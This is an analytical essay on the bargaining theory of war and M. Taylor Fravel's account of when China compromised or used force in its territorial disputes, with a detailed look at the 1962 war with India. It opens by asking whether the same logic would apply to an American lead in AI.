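# Declining bargaining power and China's use of force: the territorial record and what it implies about an American AI lead

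## What does it mean to fight because bargaining power is falling?

Since 1949 the People's Republic of China has had territorial disputes with every country on its land border and several across the water. It has offered concessions in most of them. In *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, found that China used force in six of its twenty-three disputes, usually when its bargaining power in the dispute was declining. He uses "bargaining power" to mean a state's ability to control the land it claims.

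The idea that China uses force when its bargaining power is falling runs against the common worry that a country becomes more aggressive as it gets stronger. The idea is now also applied to artificial intelligence. If the United States holds a lead in AI, Beijing might see that lead as the same kind of loss and react in the same way. Whether that follows depends on what China was losing in the older disputes and why such a loss would lead a country to fight.

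### Why a costly war needs explaining

Wars kill people and destroy property, and governments know this beforehand. Both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war would eventually produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they fight instead, and much of the modern theory of war starts from his framing of that question.

In Fearon's example, two people bargain over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In whole dollars, those splits run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and its opponent a and b, measured as shares of the stake. Then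 any division that gives A more than p − a and less than p + b leaves both better off than war. This range exists as long as fighting costs something. Fearon needs only three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, leaders do not seek risk for its own sake, and the two sides can divide the stake or make up the difference with side payments.

Many familiar explanations of war don't explain why no bargain looked better. The absence of anyone to stop a leader explains only why the leader could choose war, and a shifting balance of power explains only why war might look attractive. Fearon thought two explanations did account well for the lack of a better bargain.

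The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to exaggerate. In 1904 Japan had a far better idea than Russia of how a war between them would go. But Russian leaders would have discounted a boast, and revealing the war plan to back it up would have spoiled the plan. To be believed, a state may have to do something a bluffer wouldn't dare do, such as mobilising troops or starting a limited engagement.

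The second explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when neither side has secrets. Two states can agree on who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and still fight, because the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. No court or other authority can enforce the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applied the idea to stakes that cannot be divided, such as a holy site. He pointed out that the two sides could toss a weighted coin with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser may refuse to hand over the prize.

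### Preventive war and preemptive attack

The commitment problem gives a precise meaning to the older idea of preventive war. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) defines a preventive war as one that a state fights now "in order to avoid the risks of war under worsening circumstances later". The motive depends on relative decline as leaders perceive it, so a country that is growing quickly can still have a preventive motive if its adversary is growing faster.

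A preventive attack differs from a preemptive one, though people often use the words interchangeably. A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes the enemy is about to attack and wants the advantage of going first. That state typically doesn't want a war but thinks one has already arrived. A state that attacks preventively does want a war, or at least prefers it to what it expects to happen otherwise. In Levy's scheme, Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields was preemptive, and its 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, since Iraq was years from being able to use whatever the reactor might have helped it build.

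Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise not to. Powell found that the same mechanism underlies both preventive and preemptive war. A state that bargains when it could have struck first gives its opponent the chance to strike, and that is also a shift in power, though a very fast one.

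Under Levy's 1987 definition, the declining state fears a later war. Fearon argued that it fears the peace it will have to accept, because the rising state would also rather avoid a war and, with its new strength, may not need one. His example is Austria-Hungary in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it would have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Vienna would have had to put up with it. Russia could have promised restraint, but no one would have believed the promise. In *Preventive War*, a 2011 commentary, Levy accepts much of this argument and lists shrinking bargaining leverage and escalating demands alongside the risk of a worse war later.

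### A worked example

A numerical example shows how large the decline has to be. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, and both value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. Holding it forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the declining state fights this year, it wins with probability 0.5, and the winner keeps the stake for good. Fighting also reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1, once. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to that state.

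Now for peace. The most the rising state can do this year is hand over the entire stake, worth 1. From next year the declining state's chance of winning a war drops to some lower number, q, and stays there. The rising state then has no reason to leave its rival more than the rival could get by fighting at the new odds, which is 10q − 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10q − 0.1).

Set that against 4.9, and war pays whenever q falls below about 0.44.

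At q = 0.3, for instance, peace is worth 3.61 to the declining state, so it attacks. But both states would do better by splitting the territory evenly forever. If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.1, each state expects 4.9 from fighting and would get 5 from the even split. The rising state would gladly agree to that split today. But both states know that a year later the declining state would settle for 2.9, so the declining state can't trust the rising state to keep the agreement.

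Fearon's general condition gives the same threshold. Preventive war is rational for the declining state when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor and c is the declining state's cost of war. Powell assumes a slightly more generous peace, in which the rising state promises the most it could credibly deliver, including everything both sides save by not fighting later. The threshold then falls to about 0.42.

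Not every decline leads to war. A drop from 0.50 to 0.44 matters so much in the example because it comes all at once. A declining state whose chances of winning fall from 0.5 to 0.25 in a single year will fight, but it has no reason to if the same fall is spread over five years, at 0.05 a year. The rising state can then compensate its rival for each step, leaving it 94 percent of the stake in the first year and a little less each year after, until it has 24 percent. At no point would the declining state do better by fighting. This illustrates Powell's central result that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is bigger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

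If the rising state can't or won't hand over the whole stake in the first year, and the two go on holding half each, the threshold rises from 0.44 to just under 0.50, so almost any drop makes war worthwhile. Governments find it hard to give up land in return for peace, and Fearon noted that nationalism has made it harder than it was for eighteenth-century princes, who routinely bought, sold and partitioned territory.

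Raising the cost of war from 0.1 to nearly 4 lowers the threshold only from 0.44 to 0.40, because a state that finds war costly today will also find it costly next year, when its rival can use that to demand more. Above 4, the declining state has no reason to fight, however far q falls. Fighting is then worth less than 1, and the state can get 1 by taking the stake this year and conceding it in every later year.

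This argument depends on assumptions that fit real disputes imperfectly. It assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, that both sides know the odds, that the decline is certain and permanent, that war settles the dispute permanently, and that the declining state has no alternative to fighting. The last assumption is probably the least realistic. Levy points out that a declining state can look for allies, buy arms or rebuild its economy, and that it may decide the shift is temporary. Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China acquire nuclear weapons. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Levy could think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, so he prefers to treat it as one cause among several instead of a type of war.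 Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He argues that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance.

Territory adds another complication because land can itself be a source of strength. Whoever holds the Golan Heights has the better military position, so conceding them also shifts the odds in the next round of bargaining. Fearon (1997) studied this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Small concessions that bring small shifts in strength don't lead to war, even if one leads to another. For this problem to cause war, a concession must shift strength sharply, as when one ridge or river crossing changes the military balance. Powell calculated how large the shift must be to guarantee war if fighting destroys a fixed share of what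 is at stake. When that share is a tenth, a single concession must move the odds by at least 11 percentage points, and he thought few pieces of territory would have that large an effect.

### Fravel's version

Levy and most other writers on preventive war have in mind a state's power in general. Specific quarrels are secondary for them, and a state may fight over nothing more definite than its future. Fravel brought the logic down to the level of a single dispute, where the quarrel is already there and leaders can see fairly well what they are losing. (Thomas Christensen, whose work on China influenced his, had looked at the country's overall position.)

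In Fravel's account, a state's bargaining power in a territorial dispute has two components. The first is the share of the contested land it already holds, because its opponent would bear the burden of dislodging it. The second is its ability to project military power over the whole contested area, including the parts it claims but doesn't control. For this second component, only the local military balance matters. A large army with several frontiers to guard can spare only part of its strength for each, and a country that is much stronger overall may still be unable to reach a disputed island.

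Each component is a matter of degree, but Fravel uses the extremes to define four ideal types of position: strong, dominant, inferior and weak. Leaders in a strong or dominant position can expect to get what they want through diplomacy eventually, while those in an inferior or weak position have little hope of doing so. His example of a weak position is China's claim to Taiwan, because Beijing controls little of the disputed land and lacked the means to conquer the island when he was writing.

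In this theory, the direction in which a state's bargaining power is moving matters more than its starting level. Claimants are always trying to improve their positions, and each can usually match what the other does. Force becomes more likely when one pulls ahead and the other concludes that it is losing. Because the division of the land is often fixed, the most common cause of such a shift is a change in the local military balance: more troops in the disputed area, stronger fortifications, a more threatening posture nearby, or new weapons suited to fighting there. Political acts can have a similar effect. A government may pass a law incorporating the territory, build a road into it, or hold an election there to make its rule look legitimate. Sometimes one side also gains land without a battle by occupying an area that neither had held.

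Many of these moves look defensive to whoever makes them. A government that fortifies a line it already holds will probably think it is protecting the status quo, while a rival that regards the line as illegitimate sees the new bunkers as making an injustice permanent. Both sides can continue this way for years, each convinced that it is only responding to the other.

A state that decides it is losing can use force in two ways. It can seize land, which directly increases its share. Fravel expects this mostly near the start of a dispute, when the claimants are racing to occupy empty land. Or it can use force to signal that it will not let its claim lapse and that further pressure will have consequences. He expects signalling above all from states whose position is inferior or weak, especially if they cannot project power over the whole disputed area.

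Signalling fits the worked example badly. In that example, the declining state fights to settle the dispute while its odds are still good. A bombardment meant as a signal neither settles the dispute nor changes the odds. If it works, it does so through Fearon's other explanation, private information. The opponent learns something about the attacker's determination that words could not have conveyed, and eases off. Fravel cites Fearon on this point. His theory therefore draws on both mechanisms. The preventive motive gives the state a reason to act, and the information problem explains why the act can be so limited.

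This also helps resolve an apparent contradiction between Fravel and Levy. Levy expects weaker states to fight preventive wars only rarely, because they would probably lose. Fravel expects the state with the weaker claim to be more sensitive to the same amount of decline, and more likely to use force over it. Part of the contradiction disappears because a strong country can have a weak claim. And a state that only wants to send a message doesn't have to be able to win a war, as long as it has enough force to make the point and some confidence that the other side won't escalate.

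Evidence from outside China gives the theory some support. Fravel cites statistical studies of territorial disputes in which the most violent pairs of states were usually close to evenly matched, and the somewhat weaker side often struck first. This fits a theory of decline, since a small military move between near-equals can change the long-run outlook. *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* (2017) fits less neatly. It found that when the weaker state held the disputed land, conflict became more likely as the other state grew stronger. The most natural explanation is that a rising claimant starts to demand what it could now win, but the pattern could also come from nervous holders striking while they still can. Bobić's *Words or Swords* (2012), though only a master's thesis at Leiden University, adds modest support for Fravel's approach, which it applied to Russia's disputes and found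 to explain a slight majority of them.

In Fravel's theory, two other things make a state more or less sensitive to a decline in its bargaining power. One is the military, economic or symbolic value of the land. This value seldom changes much during a dispute, so it explains which disputes are more dangerous better than it explains when a particular one turns violent. But it can rise if someone finds oil, or if a growing economy makes existing resources worth more.

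The other is the rest of the state's security situation, at home and abroad. A government facing a revolt or a second hostile neighbour is likely to suspect that an opponent who presses a claim is exploiting its weakness. It also doubts that it could resist more pressure later, and worries that looking weak will bring further unrest. The same decline in its position therefore seems larger than it would in a quiet year. Fravel considers force most likely when an adversary is applying pressure, the land is important, and the government faces other serious threats.

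In this theory, trouble at home therefore makes force more likely, but only by magnifying a decline in bargaining power that is already under way. Fravel had argued in a 2005 article that internal threats also led Beijing to compromise. The two claims are compatible as long as the neighbour's behaviour differs between the cases. A government facing a rebellion has good reason to make concessions to a neighbour that will cooperate in return, and to use force against one that is exploiting the rebellion to take territory.

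## Did Beijing compromise when it was secure?

Fravel's 2005 article *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* argues that Beijing usually offered land to its neighbours when it felt insecure at home, for example during a revolt in Tibet and after the Tiananmen protests. People often summarise his argument about concessions as "China compromises when secure", which is close to the opposite.

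A government can be secure against foreign armies and still fear its own people, as China's was in the early 1990s. The Soviet collapse had removed the main military threat to its northern border, but the protests of 1989 and the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe had left Chinese leaders worried about their own survival. China offered compromises in eight disputes during that decade. Someone who considers only the foreign threat could easily mistake these compromises for the generosity of a secure country.

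Military strength did play a part. China has a large army and can move it to its land borders fairly easily, so a neighbour is unlikely to take a concession there as a sign of weakness. But China's advantage on land changed little after 1949, while its offers came in clusters. Strength may explain why Beijing could safely give up land, but not why it did so in 1960 after refusing in 1956.

### What China gave up

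By 2005 China had offered to compromise in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes. Fravel counts an offer to divide the land or to drop a claim as a compromise. The offers covered all 16 "frontier" disputes along the land border, one of the four disputes over offshore islands, and none of the three "homeland" disputes (Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao). Fifteen of the 17 ended in a settlement, while those with India and Bhutan remained open. China also settled the disputes over Hong Kong and Macao, but Britain and Portugal agreed to hand over all of both territories.

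In most of the settlements for which Fravel gives figures, China ended up with half of the disputed land or less.

| Neighbour | First boundary agreement or treaty | Disputed area (sq km) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burma | 1960 | 1,909 | 18% |
| Nepal | 1960 | 2,476 | 6% |
| Mongolia | 1962 | 16,808 | 29% |
| Pakistan | 1963 | 8,806 | 60% |
| Afghanistan | 1963 | about 7,400 | none |
| Soviet Union (eastern border) | 1991 | about 1,000 | 52% |
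| Laos | 1991 | 18 | 50% |
| Kazakhstan | 1994 | 2,420 | about 22% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1996 | 3,656 | about 32% |
| Tajikistan | 1999 | 28,430 | 4% of the Pamirs, half of the rest |
| Vietnam | 1999 | 227 | 50% |

These percentages show China's share of the disputed land, not how much land it lost. China gave up territory it held in the settlement with Pakistan, even though that looks like its hardest bargain in the table. According to *Undesired Outcomes*, an archive-based article on China's border diplomacy in the early Cold War, China controlled 82 percent of the disputed land before the talks. Its share fell to 60 percent because it handed over 1,942 square kilometres. The much larger concession to Tajikistan consisted mostly of dropping a claim to the Pamir mountains that China had pressed since the nineteenth century. Scholars also disagree on some of the figures. For Mongolia, *Undesired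 Outcomes* puts China's share at 35 percent of the same area.

### How unrest can lead to concessions

Fravel's 2005 article describes a "diversionary peace", roughly the reverse of what political scientists call diversionary war, in which a government in trouble picks a fight abroad to distract its critics or rally the country. People often expect governments to do this, but Fravel (2010) noted in *The Limits of Diversion* that statistical tests of the link between unrest at home and conflict abroad had given mixed and often contradictory results.

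The argument starts with the three options a government has in a territorial dispute: it can use force, offer concessions, or delay, which means repeating its claim and otherwise doing nothing. Delay is usually the least risky, because a war may spread or end in defeat, and a leader who gives away land may lose office. The neighbour whose land is claimed won't trust the government or cooperate much, but in quiet times the government can live with that.

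A revolt near the border makes the neighbour's cooperation more valuable to the government. The neighbour can shelter the rebels, arm them or even intervene, or it can help by sealing the border, closing rebel camps, handing over their leaders and affirming that the rebellious region belongs to the state. The government may value this help more than the disputed land and offer the land in exchange. Unrest far from the border can have a similar effect, because the government then wants trade, diplomatic recognition, or simply a calm frontier so that it can concentrate on its problems at home. The more it values the land, the worse the internal threat must be before a compromise looks attractive.

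China is unusually exposed to this problem. Ethnic minorities make up less than a tenth of its population but live across about 60 percent of its territory, mostly near its borders. Of the 135 counties on the land border, 107 are in ethnic autonomous areas. When the communists took power in 1949, many people in these regions had closer ties with neighboring countries than with the Chinese heartland.

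The same reasoning explains why Beijing rarely offered to compromise elsewhere. A rival claimant to an uninhabited reef can do little to help China put down a revolt, and China can maintain its own claim with little effort. Chinese leaders have tied unification with Taiwan to the party's right to rule, so a concession there could further weaken an already insecure government.

### From Tibet to Xinjiang

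Before 1959 Beijing was in no hurry to settle its borders in the Himalayas. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, briefly discussed the border in 1954 and agreed to leave the issue alone. Nepal asked for talks in 1956, and China postponed them. Talks with Burma stalled in early 1957 because China would not accept Burmese demands over four areas.

Then armed uprisings in the Tibetan part of Sichuan province grew into a revolt across Tibet itself. At its height, in late 1958 and early 1959, perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of Tibet outside Lhasa, Shigatse and the main highways. In August 1959, Chinese troops who were chasing rebels south clashed with Indian soldiers. Two weeks later, the Politburo decided to seek a negotiated settlement with India, and by early October Zhou had approached Burma and Nepal as well.

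In January 1960 China accepted many of the Burmese demands it had refused three years earlier, and in March it reached a preliminary agreement with Nepal. Around the same time it got permission to carry out limited military operations against Tibetan rebels on Nepalese soil and against leftover Chinese Nationalist troops in Burma. Fravel argues that China made concessions in exchange for this kind of help with security. He finds the same reasoning in Chinese military regulations from May 1960, which stated that stabilising the south-west quickly would require stability outside the border as well as inside.

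Zhou hoped for a similar deal with India. In April 1960 he told Nehru that China would accept India's position in the eastern part of the border if India accepted Chinese sovereignty over Aksai Chin, a high plateau in the west. The deal would have left China with 26 percent of the disputed land, but Nehru refused it.

Two years later China was in worse trouble. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid growth through mass mobilisation and collective farming, had ended in a famine that killed 20 to 30 million people. The economy shrank by 27 percent in 1961. In the spring of 1962 more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union, across a border that China guarded with 110 soldiers.

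China had turned down Mongolia's requests for border talks in 1957 and 1960, and Pakistan's in 1959 and 1961. Between February and June 1962 it agreed to talk to Pakistan, pressed Mongolia to negotiate and took up the border with North Korea. It had draft or final agreements with all three by the end of the year. In 1964 Chinese and Soviet negotiators reached a consensus on their eastern border, but the talks broke off after Mao told Japanese visitors that China had yet to settle accounts over land lost to the tsars.

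The link between unrest and compromise is weaker after Tiananmen. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had already made the key move in 1986, when he accepted the main channel of the border rivers as the boundary, and talks had resumed in 1987. They sped up after 1989, when Beijing stopped insisting on settling the eastern and western sectors together, and the two sides agreed on a draft in 1990. Fravel stresses this date because the full extent of Soviet weakness was not yet known, which makes it hard to read the deal as a response to American dominance. China also agreed to split its disputed land evenly with Laos and, eventually, Vietnam. Western governments had imposed sanctions on China, and it wanted friendly socialist neighbours and more trade across its borders.

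The Central Asian settlements are harder to reconcile with the idea that China takes whatever its power allows. After the Soviet collapse, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan were new, weak states facing Chinese claims to more than 34,000 square kilometres. But Xinjiang was going through a wave of demonstrations, bombings and assassinations, and China settled for a small part of what it claimed. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, closed newspapers and arrested suspected militants. In a leaked 1996 document, the Communist Party told officials to use diplomacy to get neighbouring countries to restrain separatists on their territory.

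Fravel names three compromises that he can't explain by unrest at home. In 1956 China offered Burma a partial exchange of land to calm the border after a clash between patrols. In 1957 Mao gave White Dragon Tail Island to North Vietnam to help it against the United States. In 2004 China and Russia divided two river islands, probably because Beijing wanted closer ties with Moscow. White Dragon Tail is the only offshore dispute in which China has compromised, so unrest at home has never led it to give up an offshore island.

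The Cultural Revolution also fits the theory poorly, because the country was in chaos from 1966 to 1969 and Beijing offered no compromises. Fravel replies that the leaders had created the chaos themselves and that the foreign ministry had stopped functioning. That is plausible, but it narrows the theory to fit the case. And the 17 disputes are not independent tests, because most of the offers fall into four episodes. Anything else that happened during an episode could explain all the offers made in it.

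### Was the danger at home or abroad?

The settlements of the early 1960s have a serious rival explanation. *China's Policy of Conciliation and Reduction (Sanhe Yishao)* (Hyer 2017) treats those with Burma, Nepal and Pakistan as part of a response to China's worsening position abroad. China was falling out with the Soviet Union and India, and the United States was becoming more involved in Southeast Asia. Some senior officials wanted to ease tensions with all three countries and cut back support for foreign revolutionaries. They called this policy "three conciliations and one reduction". Its main advocate was Wang Jiaxiang, who ran the party's International Liaison Department.

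Some of the best evidence for this view comes from conversations with Indian officials. In April 1960 Chen Yi, China's foreign minister, told a confidant of Nehru that the United States might attack at any time and that it would be stupid to create tension with India as well. Hyer also rejects a popular Indian theory that China settled with its other neighbours mainly to isolate India. Pakistan first raised the border issue in late 1959, but China held back for more than two years, partly because a deal with Pakistan could have ruined the chances of one with India.

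Fravel anticipated this kind of argument and objects mainly to its timing. China made its offers to Burma, Nepal and India by April 1960, but Moscow did not decide to withdraw its remaining experts from China until July. China then waited more than a year to open talks with Mongolia and Pakistan. If China was seeking its neighbours' support against the Soviet Union, it also had little reason to pursue a border deal with Moscow, and Afghanistan would not have been much help.

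Mao was already complaining about an international "anti-China tide" in 1959, which weakens the point about July 1960. But timing also weakens Hyer's argument, because much of his evidence for the new policy dates from 1962, two years after the agreements with Burma and Nepal.

The two explanations also overlap. Wang's memoir cites both hostility on all sides and the need to concentrate on repairing the economy as reasons for conciliation. Because China was in a bad position at home and abroad in those years, they are a poor test of which problem mattered more. The 1990s are a better test, because the military threat from abroad had shrunk while unrest at home had grown. China began making concessions again, which favours Fravel's explanation. He doesn't claim that domestic trouble is the only thing that leads to compromise, and he says in a footnote that external threats can also make delay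 more harmful. He expected external factors to matter more in any future settlement with India, since Beijing's control over its frontier regions had become stronger.

A Chinese government plan from July 1958 complicates both accounts. According to *Undesired Outcomes*, a new Borders Committee proposed settling the border with Mongolia that year and those with the Soviet Union, Vietnam and North Korea the next. Burma, India, Afghanistan and Kashmir would follow within two or three years. The Tibetan revolt had not yet reached its peak and the Great Leap had only just begun, so Beijing evidently wanted fixed borders before either became a crisis.

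But wanting a settlement didn't mean Beijing would give up land for one. In 1957 Zhou had set out a policy of conceding "not a single inch" of territory, but China gave up land in every border treaty it signed in the early 1960s. Insecurity seems to have changed the terms Beijing would accept more than it changed Beijing's wish to settle. *Undesired Outcomes* judges the results harshly, because China negotiated when it was weak and got little lasting goodwill in return. On the evening that Mongolia signed its treaty, the Mongolian leader told Zhou that he fully supported Moscow in its quarrel with Beijing.

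### Concessions and war in 1962

In October 1962 China concluded a border treaty with North Korea, opened border talks with Mongolia and Pakistan, and went to war with India. The government faced the same troubles at home in all four cases, so those troubles alone can't explain why it treated India differently.

Fravel argues that whether China uses force or makes concessions depends on whether its hold on the disputed land is weakening. Pakistan, Mongolia and North Korea were willing to negotiate, and China could expect quieter borders in return for land. India, however, was setting up new military posts in the disputed areas. It would discuss only the western sector, and only if China first withdrew from everything India claimed there. Chinese leaders had just finished putting down the revolt in Tibet and suspected India of wanting to turn the region into a buffer state. They could not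 secure calm on that border by giving up land, and if they waited, India would have more posts.

The troubles at home probably made the Indian posts look even more threatening. *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (Fravel 2023) warns that Chinese leaders who feel weak may lash out to deter others from taking advantage.

But pressure from a neighbour did not always lead China to use force. *Undesired Outcomes* describes Mongolia as occupying more than 17,000 square kilometres of disputed land by 1958 and demanding much more. It also describes North Korea as deliberately timing its request for talks for February 1962, when China was poor and isolated. (Fravel's interviewees recalled instead that China pushed for the talks.) China gave way to both countries. One likely reason is that Mongolia and North Korea would settle for land that China could spare. India's claim, by contrast, included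 Aksai Chin, where the road between Xinjiang and Tibet ran.

Another possibility is that Mao lost patience with moderation. He turned against the conciliatory line in September 1962. Hyer cites the historian Roderick MacFarquhar's view that, without that turn, Zhou and the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, would probably not have chosen to fight India. But China reached its agreements with Mongolia and Pakistan that December, after both Mao's turn and the war.

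## When has China used force over its borders and islands?

By Fravel's count, China used force in six of its twenty-three territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005, sixteen times in all, including the 1962 war with India. Fravel wanted to explain why China fought over those six and not the others, and why it fought when it did. Constant factors, such as the value of Aksai Chin or China's authoritarian government, can't explain why the war with India came in 1962 and not in 1960.

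### What Fravel counted

Fravel follows the Correlates of War project, an academic database on armed conflict, and counts occupations of territory, blockades, raids, clashes and wars as uses of force. He set a minimum of one battalion or its naval equivalent, to include only decisions that China's top leaders had clearly authorised. Smaller clashes between border guards or patrol boats count only if China seized disputed land.

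| Dispute | Uses of force |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1950–54: clashes over coastal islands; 1954: shelling of Jinmen; 1955: seizure of the Dachen Islands; 1958: shelling of Jinmen and Mazu; 1995–96: missile tests |
| Border with India | 1959–61: expansion in Aksai Chin; 1962: offensive along the border; 1967: clashes at Nathu La; 1986: occupation of Sumdurong Chu |
| Border with Vietnam | 1980, 1981 and 1984: assaults on hilltops |
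| Spratly Islands | 1988: occupation of six reefs and islets; 1994: occupation of Mischief Reef |
| Eastern border with the Soviet Union | 1969: ambush on Zhenbao Island |
| Paracel Islands | 1974: seizure of the Crescent Group |

He leaves out two episodes because he thinks China was not fighting for territory in them. In 1965 China mobilised troops on the Indian border to help Pakistan in its war with India, and clashes followed. In 1979 it invaded Vietnam, mainly to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in Southeast Asia. He also leaves out land that China occupied before rival claims had taken shape, such as the parts of the western Himalayas its troops entered in 1950.

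The restriction to territory probably doesn't distort the picture much. An abstract for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, based on a different dataset, attributes 84 percent of China's uses of military force to unresolved territorial disputes. A bigger problem is that each entry counts once, whatever its size, so the 1962 offensive has the same weight as the 1986 occupation of a single observation post that Indian troops had left for the winter.

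### Strong neighbours and weak claims

On land, China fought only neighbours with armies large enough to challenge its hold on the border: India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. It made concessions to much weaker neighbours, such as Burma and Kazakhstan, instead of using force.

Elsewhere, China fought where its claims were weak. In 1949 it held none of the Nationalist-controlled territory around Taiwan and less than half of the offshore islands it claimed. Its claims to the Senkaku Islands, Hong Kong and Macao were also weak, but it has not used force over the Senkakus, which Japan controls, and it recovered Hong Kong and Macao through negotiation.

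Fravel also stresses that China has used force to take less than 3 percent of all the territory it has contested. The areas he lists total roughly 238,000 square kilometres, so 3 percent would be about 7,000. Nearly all the land China seized was in the western Himalayas. But China won some small places completely. It ended up with all of the Paracels, for example, which have only about 10 square kilometres of land. One would also expect a merely cautious country to seize little land, so the low figure supports Fravel's theory only weakly.

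These comparisons show where China's position could have declined, not whether it did. Local military balances are hard to measure, so Fravel compares the total number of soldiers in each country's armed forces, even though his theory concerns the forces each could bring to the disputed area. Finding out whether China's position was declining before it fought requires examining the individual decisions to use force.

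### India, 1962

When the dispute with India began in 1953, hardly any troops guarded the border. India discovered China's road across Aksai Chin in 1958, and the Tibetan revolt of 1959 brought soldiers from both countries to the border. As Garver recounts in *China's Decision for War with India in 1962* (2006), Mao responded to the first deadly clash by proposing that both sides withdraw 20 kilometres, and he wanted China to withdraw alone if India refused. Chinese troops pulled back and stopped patrolling near the border.

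In the western sector, though, China kept building posts. By late 1961 India's Intelligence Bureau had reported as many as twenty-one new ones, which gave China control of another 4,600 square kilometres. About 9,000 more square kilometres were unoccupied. Whiting (1975), in *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence*, described the posts as a way to protect the road and saw no significant military build-up by either side between 1959 and 1962.

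Fravel counts this expansion as a use of force, but he identifies no Indian gain that might have prompted it. In his account, India was the side losing ground in 1961. In November of that year Nehru ordered the army to set up more posts in the disputed areas, which became known as the forward policy. Jensen (2012) notes in *A Game of Chess and a Battle of Wits* that the troops who went forward the following spring were few and lightly armed. Even so, by the end of the summer India had built thirty-six posts in the western sector, some behind Chinese positions, and occupied 3,000 square kilometres there. It built another thirty-four in the east, several north of the McMahon Line, the boundary India itself claimed.

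China tried milder responses before it went to war. At first its soldiers withdrew when they met a new Indian post, which encouraged India to build more. Mao then ordered them to stand their ground and surround the Indian posts with their own, but to avoid bloodshed, a policy he called "armed coexistence". China was also still seeking talks. At a conference in Geneva in July, Chen Yi suggested to the Indian defence minister, Krishna Menon, that they announce future talks on preventing clashes. Menon declined and told him that Indian maps already showed clearly where the border was.

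Garver finds that nearly all Indian leaders expected China to back down. According to India's official history of the war, the government went from occupying empty land to trying to push back Chinese posts. In late August, General Lei Yingfu, a senior planner on China's General Staff, reported that China could no longer stop the Indian advance without fighting.

The final crisis began at Dhola, an Indian post below a ridge in the eastern sector. Chinese troops moved in around it in September, and the Indian government ordered its army to drive them off the ridge. On 18 October an enlarged Politburo meeting approved a war, which began two days later. Mao's reasoning was that of preventive war. One participant remembered him telling the meeting that India's provocations were getting worse, and that a counterattack would stabilize the border and make a peaceful settlement possible.

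China was losing land, but its intelligence reports showed that it had a clear advantage in troops, heavy weapons and supply roads near the front. Indian soldiers were short of winter clothing and even food. Snow would soon close the passes, and by the middle of 1963 India might be better prepared. In terms of Fravel's theory, one component of China's bargaining power, the land it held, was declining, while the other, its military strength, was still great enough to reverse the loss.

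China also had reason to think that India would be its only opponent. In June the American ambassador in Warsaw had told his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support a Nationalist invasion of the mainland, and the Chinese diplomat later learned that this assurance had weighed heavily in Beijing's decision. In mid-October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to stand by China if war broke out. Both assurances made it safer for China to attack India, though neither gave it a reason to do so.

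Chinese leaders also went to war because they had concluded that India mistook their restraint for weakness and that only a painful defeat would correct the mistake. Two days before the Politburo met, Lei told Mao that Nehru thought China would threaten but not fight. This motive is much closer to Fearon's problem of private information than to his commitment problem, because India did not know how far China would go and months of warnings had failed to convince it.

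Garver judges that Chinese leaders saw the border situation accurately but were badly wrong about Tibet. They blamed India for the Tibetan revolt and believed Nehru wanted to seize the region. In fact, India had refused to sponsor Tibet's appeal to the United Nations in 1950, and until mid-1959 it allowed trade that helped supply Chinese troops in Tibet. Garver thinks China might have responded less violently if its leaders had understood Nehru better. So the loss of ground was real, but Mao overestimated the danger.

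Some writers date the decision much earlier. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, quotes the American security analyst Bruce Riedel, who says Mao had probably decided by 1959 to take firm action against Nehru. If Mao had already settled on war, the forward policy could not have caused it. But firm action may not have meant war. Mao withdrew in autumn 1959 and repeatedly gave orders in 1962 to avoid bloodshed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to attack.

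China halted after a week, then launched a larger offensive in November when India resumed its attacks. At the end of that month China announced that it would withdraw, and India gave up the forward policy. Of the cases outside Taiwan, this one best supports Fravel's argument, because Indian and Chinese sources agree on the main point, that India was moving troops into land that China either held or was about to take.

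### Later clashes with India

The evidence is much weaker for the fighting at Nathu La, a mountain pass between Tibet and Sikkim where Chinese and Indian troops still faced each other at close range, as they did in few other places. Chinese troops attacked Indian soldiers there on 11 September 1967, and over the next two days thirty-two Chinese and sixty-five Indians died. After its defeat in 1962 India had almost doubled its army and raised ten mountain divisions to guard its northern borders. But that expansion had been under way for years, whereas Indian troops only began to build fences and other defences at the pass in August and September 1967.

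China was then in the worst year of the Cultural Revolution, and Fravel thinks its leaders probably felt they had to answer Indian pressure forcefully. He calls this conclusion tentative because few sources exist. He quotes no Chinese leader on the decision, so the main reason to think top leaders made it is the size of the attack.

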